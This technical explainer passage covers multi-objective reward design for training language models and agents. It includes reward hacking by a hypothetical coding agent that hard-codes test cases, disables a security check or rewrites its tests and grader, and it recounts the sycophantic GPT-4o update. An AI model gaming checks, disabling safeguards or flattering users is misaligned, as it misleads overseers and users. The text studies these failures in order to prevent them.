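A reward that the policy has nearly mastered can even gain influence. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format, while 8 of 16 are correct. After each reward is normalised separately, the gap between right and wrong format is 4.0, and the gap between correct and incorrect is 1.9. The one format failure therefore gets the largest penalty, even if it was an accident. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which random variation of 0.05 in a nearly perfect score reverses the order of the two best answers. To address this, several newer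 methods, including SAW, adjust the weights automatically during training.

### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three kinds of task. For tool use, the rewards were the correctness of the model's calls to outside programs, scored from −3 to 3, and the format of its output, scored 0 or 1. For mathematics, they were a correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens. For code, they were the share of tests passed, a length reward available only to programs that passed every test, and in some runs a third reward for code that ran without errors. These are representative results:

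| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME), DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Code (CodeContests), DeepSeek-R1 7B, two rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
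| The same, three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Code with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO's advantage is clearest on the secondary objectives. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, it produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the results are weaker than the paper's summary that GDPO consistently performs better. All three models were less accurate on AIME after training with either method than before. On code with three rewards, the two methods produced programs that passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer errors.

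Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division, the change that had fixed the problem with Wang's agents. On tool use, the model never learned the required format, and 0% of its outputs complied, possibly because correctness had a range of 6 points and format only 1. When all the answers to a question tie on correctness, the division turns a small difference in format into a full-sized update. That effect was harmful when the small reward was for predictable surroundings, but it may be how the tool-using model learned its format with the division in place.

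Hu and colleagues, a different group, later found a small gap between GRPO and GDPO. They trained coding models of four sizes with their seven rewards and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The two methods scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. The group's own method beat both, so they had no reason to favour either.

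### When one reward is easier than another

In the mathematics runs, the models learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, while their accuracy dropped. This happened under both methods, even though the rewards had equal weights. A policy can meet a length limit on any problem by stopping sooner, but correct answers are harder to find. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, correctness has no effect on the advantages, which then depend only on length.

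Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the weight on length in a 7B model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Going from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point under GRPO, and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. The easy reward, length, therefore dominated over a wide range of weights, though not at every weight.

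### Conditional rewards

A conditional reward counts only if another score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{length}} & \text{if } r_{\text{correct}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this change, a short wrong answer earns nothing for being short. GDPO brought the 7B model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, compared with 53.1% without the change and 55.4% before training. More responses exceeded the length limit (12.3%, up from 0.2%), but this was still far below the original 85.6%. The weights also began to work as intended, so each reduction in the length weight produced more long responses. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about small-scale training runs, also advises making rewards depend on correctness when a policy exploits a combination of several, and describes GDPO as an idea that failed.

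*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reverses the condition. It trains models to describe images and counts the reward for good writing only if the description is close enough in length to a reference description. Length never earns points by itself, so the model has no reason to keep shortening its text once it is within the limits.

The coding agent's length signal is a penalty, so if the developers applied it only to answers that pass every test, an answer could avoid it by failing a test. They could instead give passing answers a bonus for brevity, such as one point minus one point per thousand tokens. A would then get 0.2, B 0.8 and C nothing. With equal weights, the totals are 1.8, 2.3 and 1.6, and B still wins because its special cases for the ten test dates pass every test. A conditional reward also contributes nothing when no attempt reaches the threshold, so it can't help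 a policy that always fails.

### Safety as one term in a sum

Suppose the developers subtract 0.5 points when the agent breaks a safety rule. In one attempt, the agent turns off a security check that was blocking the tests. It then passes them all and scores 1.0 for tests, 0.8 for quality and −0.2 for length. With the penalty, its total is 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. In another attempt, the agent leaves the check on and passes half the tests, for a total of 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.8. Training on these two attempts makes the agent more likely to turn off the check.

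A penalty of 100 points would put the violation last, but GRPO would then barely distinguish between the safe attempts. Suppose three safe attempts score 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and a fourth breaks the rule and scores −98. The standard deviation is about 50, so the safe attempts get advantages of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. If every attempt breaks the rule, the penalty cancels out, and the update makes the violation with the highest task score more likely.

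Meta used a conditional rule for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. One reward model scored safety, another scored helpfulness, and the rule chose between them instead of adding them:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If one answer to an unmarked prompt scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and another scores 0.30 and 0.70, a plain sum ranks the first higher, by 1.05 to 1.00. The Llama 2 rule ranks the second higher, because it gives the first its safety score of 0.10 and the second its helpfulness score of 0.30. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89% of the responses below the 0.15 safety threshold in a test set were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On unmarked prompts, the other unsafe responses could earn full marks for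 helpfulness. Because the rule compares scores from two different scales, it also ranks an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 above a safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, apply safety after normalisation instead. They trained a model to talk with simulated dementia patients, and a second model judged whether each conversation contained a violation, such as permission to do something dangerous. A conversation judged to contain a violation gets a fixed negative advantage, $-\lambda$, whatever else it achieves, while the rest keep the advantage they earned on the other rewards. This still discourages violations when every attempt in the group contains one. Violations rank below every safe conversation only if $-\lambda$ is lower than the worst advantage a safe conversation can get. If the judge misses a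 violation, the conversation keeps its full advantage.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and, late on Sunday, changed the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

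The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions when it decided to release the update, and it later called that decision wrong.

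The new reward signal made the live comparison less reliable, because OpenAI's measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the signal used. A model trained to earn approval would likely do well on those measures whether or not its answers had improved.

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal, that its tests missed the problem, and that it released the model despite testers' doubts. It is more cautious about the cause. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it calls this an early assessment and says each change "may have played a part". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI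 gives no weights and describes no training run without the thumbs signal, so its account doesn't establish how much that signal contributed.

The proposed mechanism is plausible, because a signal can lose influence while its weight stays the same. An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They added a third reward for answers likely to receive a heart emoji from users, and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the model with the 0.1 weight received 9.7% more hearts than the one with zero weight, and the model with the 0.3 weight received 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by a similar amount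 in both versions, although the weights on helpfulness and safety had not changed. Too much emphasis on hearts also led the model to end its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

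## Weights that change during training

The balance between objectives can shift during training even if their weights stay fixed, but developers also change the rewards deliberately. They may add a temporary bonus to help a policy get started, change the weights on a schedule, raise the weight on safety until the policy stays within a limit, or shift weight towards what the policy hasn't yet learned.

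### Shaping rewards

A policy rewarded only for completing a long task may almost never earn any reward, so it has little to learn from. A common remedy is to add smaller rewards for progress, known as shaping rewards, but these can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides on reward shaping, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20–50 metres.

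Klassen's simplified version has four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each move, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. If the designers add 3 points for each move to the right that doesn't reach the goal, that move earns 2 points while a move left still loses 1, so going right and then left earns a net 1 point. Since the number of moves is unlimited, the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

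Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designers give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any rough measure of progress. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward still counts if it arrives one step later. Over a run of three steps, the bonuses add up to:

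$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, however long the run is. If the potential is zero once the run has ended, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. In the row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give 3 extra points for a step right, but they now take away 3 for a step left. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

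For the coding agent, the potential could be the share of its ten tests that currently pass. A simple bonus of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass would reward the agent for breaking a test and repairing it. The potential-based version also deducts 0.1 when a test breaks, so the agent gains nothing by doing this. The potential must return to zero at the end of the session, so an agent that finishes with all ten tests passing must lose a full point. If the developers leave out this final deduction, the bonuses and other deductions add up to the improvement in the pass rate between start and finish, which permanently raises the weight on tests.

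Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless it is based on a potential, any bonus that depends on moves between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Developers who use such a bonus therefore need to know more about their own environment. Potentials can also change during training, an extension that the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit to a 2012 paper by Devlin and Kudenko.

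### What the guarantee leaves open

Training a large model normally stops well short of the best possible policy. Part of the guarantee still holds because, as Klassen points out, the bonus shifts the value of every policy equally, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. But the guarantee doesn't determine which imperfect policy a run ends with.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this precise for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with its estimates for each state $s$ raised by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical updates and, under nearly all common methods of choosing actions, pick each action with the same probability. A potential-based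 bonus therefore has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. Optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time when actions have predictable results. Two runs with different potentials share the same best policy, but if the developers stop both after a week, one may have found the goal and the other not.

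With GRPO, a potential-based bonus may have no effect. All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so if the trainer adds up the rewards over each attempt, every attempt gets the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The bonus can help only if the trainer gives separate credit to individual steps.

### From individual to team reward

Large projects have often used shaping without the guarantee. In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, winning at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes rewards for winning and for many smaller achievements, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. The team modelled these loosely on potential-based shaping but notes that its guarantees don't apply. For example,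 a character that gains gold keeps the reward even if it later loses the gold. The shaped reward could also diverge from the chance of winning. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55% of games against the original. The shaped reward had hardly changed, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training had never found the improvement.

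Each of the five characters on a team ran a copy of the same network. If every character received the whole team's reward, each would often get credit for something a teammate did, which makes learning noisy. If each received only its own reward, it would have no reason to make sacrifices for the team. OpenAI blended the two with a number $\tau$ called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

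Here $\rho_i$ is character $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the team's average. Suppose one character earns 10 points and its four teammates earn none, for an average of 2. With $\tau = 0.3$, that character receives 7.6 points and each teammate receives 0.6. With $\tau = 0.8$, it receives 3.6 and each teammate receives 1.6. The team's total is 10 either way, so the schedule changes only how the points are divided.

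In small test runs, no team spirit worked best at the start, and a value of 0.5 worked best once the agents had become moderately skilled. OpenAI later trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with a planned schedule for team spirit. The value started at 0.3 and, after 13 days, was raised to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to finish at 1.0, which matches the real aim of winning as a team, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill before reaching that stage. Berner and colleagues expected full team spirit to be best late in training, though their small test runs covered only early learning.

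### Curiosity that fades

Another temporary reward, the curiosity bonus, rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It is roughly the opposite of the prediction reward that led Wang's household agents to settle where nothing unexpected happened. It helps in games where points are rare, but it can distract an agent from points that are easy to find. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small maze with the real reward at the top and randomly moving dots in a corridor at the bottom. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards was drawn to the dots and did worse than one trained on the real reward alone.

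A planned schedule could shrink the bonus steadily, but different games need exploration at different times. Chen and colleagues instead train two policies together. One learns from the task reward only, and the other from

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{curiosity}}$$

$\alpha$ rises when the curious policy earns less on the task than its companion policy, so that curiosity has relatively less weight, and falls when the curious policy earns more. In the maze, $\alpha$ fell for the first half-million frames, levelled off as the agent found the real reward, and later rose.

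Across 61 Atari games, this method had a 65% chance of outscoring an agent trained on the task reward alone, compared with 49% for a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight. The adaptive method also had a 59% chance of beating a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose over time, which is consistent with such a schedule, but in some it fell. In the game Carnival, a late return to exploration coincided with a jump in the score.

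### A penalty that responds to a limit

The number $\alpha$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. The same tool can enforce the kind of safety requirement that a fixed weight cannot. Suppose the developers want the highest average reward $J_R(\pi)$ from policies whose average safety cost $J_C(\pi)$ is at most $d$. They combine the two into one expression, with a penalty $\lambda$ that can't be negative:

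$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

One can imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make $L$ as low as they like by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays below the limit, any positive $\lambda$ would raise $L$, so the opponent chooses zero and $L$ is just the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

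Training approximates the contest in small alternating steps. The policy learns from the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The penalty then takes a step that lowers $L$, and since each unit of $\lambda$ changes $L$ by $-(J_C - d)$, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The penalty rises while the policy is less safe than the limit requires and falls while it is safer.

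Return to the coding agent that can turn off a security check. Before any penalty, the attempt that turned it off scored 1.6 and the safe attempt 0.8, so the penalty has to exceed 0.8 to put the safe one first. Suppose the developers accept violations in at most 5% of sessions, start with a penalty of 0.5, and set $\eta$ to 2. Training might go like this:

| Round | Penalty | Unsafe attempt | Safe attempt | Violation rate after training | New penalty |
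|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 15% | 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.70 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3% | 1.00 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96 |

If the violation rate stays at 3%, the penalty falls by 0.04 each round. After five more rounds it is 0.76, and training favours the unsafe attempt again. The penalty can therefore swing back and forth around 0.8 for a long time, and the final policy may depend on when the developers stop training. If they set the limit at zero instead, the penalty would never fall, because a violation rate can't be negative.

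### Safe RLHF

In 2023, researchers applied this rule to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model built from people's preferences. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues collected separate judgments of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model, which scores harm, on the second. They then maximised helpfulness under a limit on the average harm score. *BeaverTails*, which introduced a dataset of such judgments, reports an early trial on the open model Alpaca-7B. After training, the model's answers to prompts designed to provoke harm had lower harm scores. A cost model produced these scores, so they would have missed any harm it didn't detect.

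A growing penalty could also make the updates too large. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. A penalty of 1 then weights helpfulness and safety equally, while a penalty of 4 gives safety four-fifths of the weight. Safe RLHF-V also adjusts the logarithm of the penalty, so the penalty can shrink but never reach zero, and estimates the current cost from a moving average. Averaging smooths out noise but delays the response when the policy suddenly becomes less safe.

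The limit applies to average cost, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. If 95 answers have a cost of −1 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and replaces that limit with a requirement that the model be safe with high probability. Another successor, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model writes each answer.

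### Training in stages

Developers can also change the set of rewards between stages. According to its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek first trained a model to imitate a small set of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. It used the resulting model to produce a much larger set of examples for another round of imitation. A second round of reinforcement learning then covered general requests as well. DeepSeek used reward models for people's preferences only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

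A developer who plans stages has to guess when the policy will be ready for each one. He and colleagues propose estimating this from the scores themselves. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), divides each reward's standard deviation $\sigma_k$ across a batch by its mean $\mu_k$, and gives each reward a weight in proportion to the result:

$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}$$

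For a yes-or-no reward that the policy earns with probability $p$, this ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A reward earned in one attempt out of ten has a ratio of 3, and one earned in nine out of ten has a ratio of 1/3, so the harder reward gets nine times the weight. The rule partly corrects GDPO's tendency to give extra influence to a nearly mastered reward. In the earlier example of 16 answers, GDPO produced a gap of 4.0 for format and 1.9 for correctness. If the whole batch has the same proportions, SAW changes these gaps to about 1.6 and 3.1.

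He and colleagues tested the method on tool use and on summaries of Reddit posts, with two rewards in each case:

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.25% | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | 34.57% | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B (out of 20) | 14.69 | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

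SAW improved the results in every comparison, but some of the gains are tiny. Each figure averages four evaluations of the trained model, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. In the summary task, the same judge model supplied the rewards and the final scores. SAW's clearest advantage is its speed. It added less than 3% to the time for each training step, whereas a rival method that compares the gradients of the separate rewards added about 160–190% and usually did no better.

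The weights also depend on where a reward's scale starts. SAW needs positive averages, so it shifts negative rewards up by the size of their lowest possible value. Suppose the coding agent's length penalty averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the ratios for tests and quality are 0.1 and 0.3. If answers can be at most 1,000 tokens long, the lowest possible value is −1, so the shifted average is 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, and length gets half of the total weight. If the maximum is 2,000 tokens, the lowest possible value is −2, so the shifted average is 1.5 and length gets only a quarter, even though the agent's answers are the same.

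This rule would work poorly for a safety signal. If 99% of sessions are safe, a reward for safety has a ratio of only 0.1, and SAW treats the remaining variation mostly as noise. But developers care about the one violation in a hundred. They can multiply SAW's weight by a fixed priority, but they have to choose that number by hand. A Lagrangian penalty also falls when the policy is safe, but rises again once violations exceed the limit.

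*APEX* (2026) trains an image generator while adjusting the weights on four rewards, for legible text, human preference, freedom from visual defects, and beauty. It gives more weight to a reward that has a strong gradient, conflicts little with the others, and is still far from its best known score. Compared with equal fixed weights, APEX raised the beauty score from 5.51 to 5.92 and did better on preference and defects, but text accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The fixed weights might therefore be better for images that depend on legible text, such as road signs. The results come from single runs. APEX also normalises the rewards separately, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

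### Whether the order of rewards matters

Suppose two teams give the coding agent the same rewards for the same number of steps, but in a different order. The final policies could differ. Say one team begins with a heavy length penalty, and the agent soon writes special cases for the tests in nearly every attempt. The team then removes the penalty and rewards thorough repairs. If the agent still writes a thorough repair 30% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain one for the update to reinforce. If the probability has fallen to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups will contain one, so training will rarely reinforce thorough repairs.

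Berner and colleagues feared an effect of this kind in Dota 2. A powerful creature called Roshan sits at a fixed place on the map, and early in training it easily killed the agents. By the time they were strong enough to defeat it, they would already have learned never to go near it. OpenAI therefore randomised Roshan's health in each training game, so that even weak agents sometimes won. OpenAI had a similar worry about the agents' movements. The agents tended to gather in a single group, which brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere, so OpenAI assigned them to different parts of the map and penalised them for leaving. When OpenAI later ran a test without the assignments, it found that they had provided little benefit.

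OpenAI also ran into trouble when it abruptly gave the network control of an action that a script had handled. The network used the action badly at first. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it, and their skill dropped. Berner and colleagues thought the agents would probably have recovered, but only after repeating a large amount of training. The team avoided the problem by introducing such changes in a small share of games and gradually increasing that share.

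The Atari results are indirect evidence that timing matters. Chen and colleagues searched for the best constant weight on curiosity in each of a selection of games, and their adaptive method still did better, which suggests that finding the right constant isn't the only difficulty. But their method also trains a second policy alongside the first, which may account for part of the difference. The tool-use experiment by He and colleagues suggests that timing matters less. Correctness stopped improving after about 25–30 steps, and SAW then shifted weight to format, which the model learned sooner than it did with fixed weights. But in the runs that used GDPO, both rewards ended at similar levels with and without SAW, so the changing weights mainly affected the speed of learning.

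Rerun offers a comparison on a much larger scale. The original OpenAI Five trained over ten months, while its developers changed the game, the network and the training settings, sometimes reversing changes that hadn't worked. Rerun started from scratch in the final version of the game, followed a simple schedule, and reached the same skill with about a fifth of the computation. The two may still have learned different habits, because a skill rating doesn't measure habits that have no effect on winning.

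## When optimising a proxy reward stops serving the intended goal

Weights and schedules set how strongly each reward signal affects training, but they can't fix a signal that measures the wrong thing. The coding agent's three signals are all proxy rewards, which stand in for the intended goal but match it imperfectly. Training on a proxy often improves the agent's actual work for a while, then may start to make it worse.

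### Wrong rule, wrong measurement, interference

A grader can compute a reward exactly as written and still favour bad work if the reward function itself is wrong. Answer B, with its special cases for ten dates, passes all ten tests. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, even though the game counted the power-ups correctly.

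In other cases, the developers choose the right quantity but measure it badly. Suppose the quality score is meant to predict what a careful engineer would think of the code, but the reward model scores code too highly for confident comments. Redefining quality wouldn't help, because the definition is already right. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model.

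An agent can also interfere with the scoring. The coding agent could rewrite the ten tests so that they always pass, or edit the program that reports the result. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark that tests for this in machine learning tasks where a single test metric decides success. It records whether an agent changes how the metric is computed or reported, and separately whether it reads the held-out test data during training. Reading the test data doesn't alter the scoring program, but the score no longer measures how well the agent's model handles new data.

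These categories overlap. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state recorded its effects, so tampering can also count as a flaw in the reward function. The categories are still useful because they call for different repairs. Developers can rewrite a bad rule, collect better data for a bad measurement, and prevent tampering by blocking the agent's access to the grader. None of these repairs addresses goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from rewards that were correct throughout training.

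### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, and the true reward captures the intended goal perfectly. If a proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair, no change to the policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. A change that leaves either value the same doesn't count as a conflict.

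Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed amount for each:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never comes with a lower true value |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
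| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The kitchen alone is worth 3, and the other two rooms together 2.5 |

Leaving out a detail is therefore sometimes safe, but a small change in the true values can make it unsafe. The safe cases also depend on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each combination of rooms.

Suppose the robot can also choose at random, and its proxy reward ignores the kitchen. A policy that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1. A policy that cleans the whole house with probability 1/6, and otherwise does nothing, has an average proxy value of 1/3 and an average true value of 1/2. The proxy ranks the second policy higher even though its true value is lower, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair after all.

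The same construction works for almost any proxy. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. We can mix these two policies by following the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. Both rewards rise steadily with $\lambda$, so any other policy ties with exactly one mixture under the true reward and exactly one under the proxy. For the kitchen-only policy, these are the mixtures with $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\lambda = 0$. If the two values of $\lambda$ differ, any mixture between them scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which makes the pair hackable. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

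When all random policies are allowed, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument above uses policies that make one random choice at the start of each run. Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for policies that make a new random choice in every state, and show that considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

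The theorem shows only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. A proxy counts as hackable whether it misranks one pair of policies in a billion or half of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and leave open when it is safe to optimise a hackable proxy a little.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

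Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the damage often comes late. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so every reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

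The simplest case has two dimensions. Suppose the coding agent makes two independent choices in each session: whether to write a thorough repair or a quick one, and whether to pad its explanation. The reward model gives one point for thoroughness and one for padding. Users gain one point from thoroughness but lose half a point from padding. The possible policies then form a square, with each side running from 0 to 1. Training that follows the steepest path raises both probabilities at the same rate until one of them reaches 1:

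| Stage | Probability of thorough repair | Probability of padding | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Thoroughness reaches its limit | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| End | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

At first, the gain from thoroughness outweighs the harm from padding. Once every repair is thorough, only more padding can raise the proxy, so the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

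In general, if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, the first part of a path that starts inside the solid raises the true reward. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A path in many dimensions hits many faces, and the true reward may start to fall at each turn. This is less likely if the angle between the rewards is small.

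Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward, using pairs of randomly generated rewards in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. About four-fifths showed no fall, although the researchers describe the effect as pervasive. The percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

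### Stopping early

The geometry suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the developers don't know the true reward, but are confident that its direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. As training turns away from the proxy's direction, each unit of change in the policy earns less proxy reward. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance the policy moves}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

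where $\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$ is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. Equivalently, training stops when $\theta$ plus the angle between the path and the proxy exceeds 90 degrees. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward would fall.

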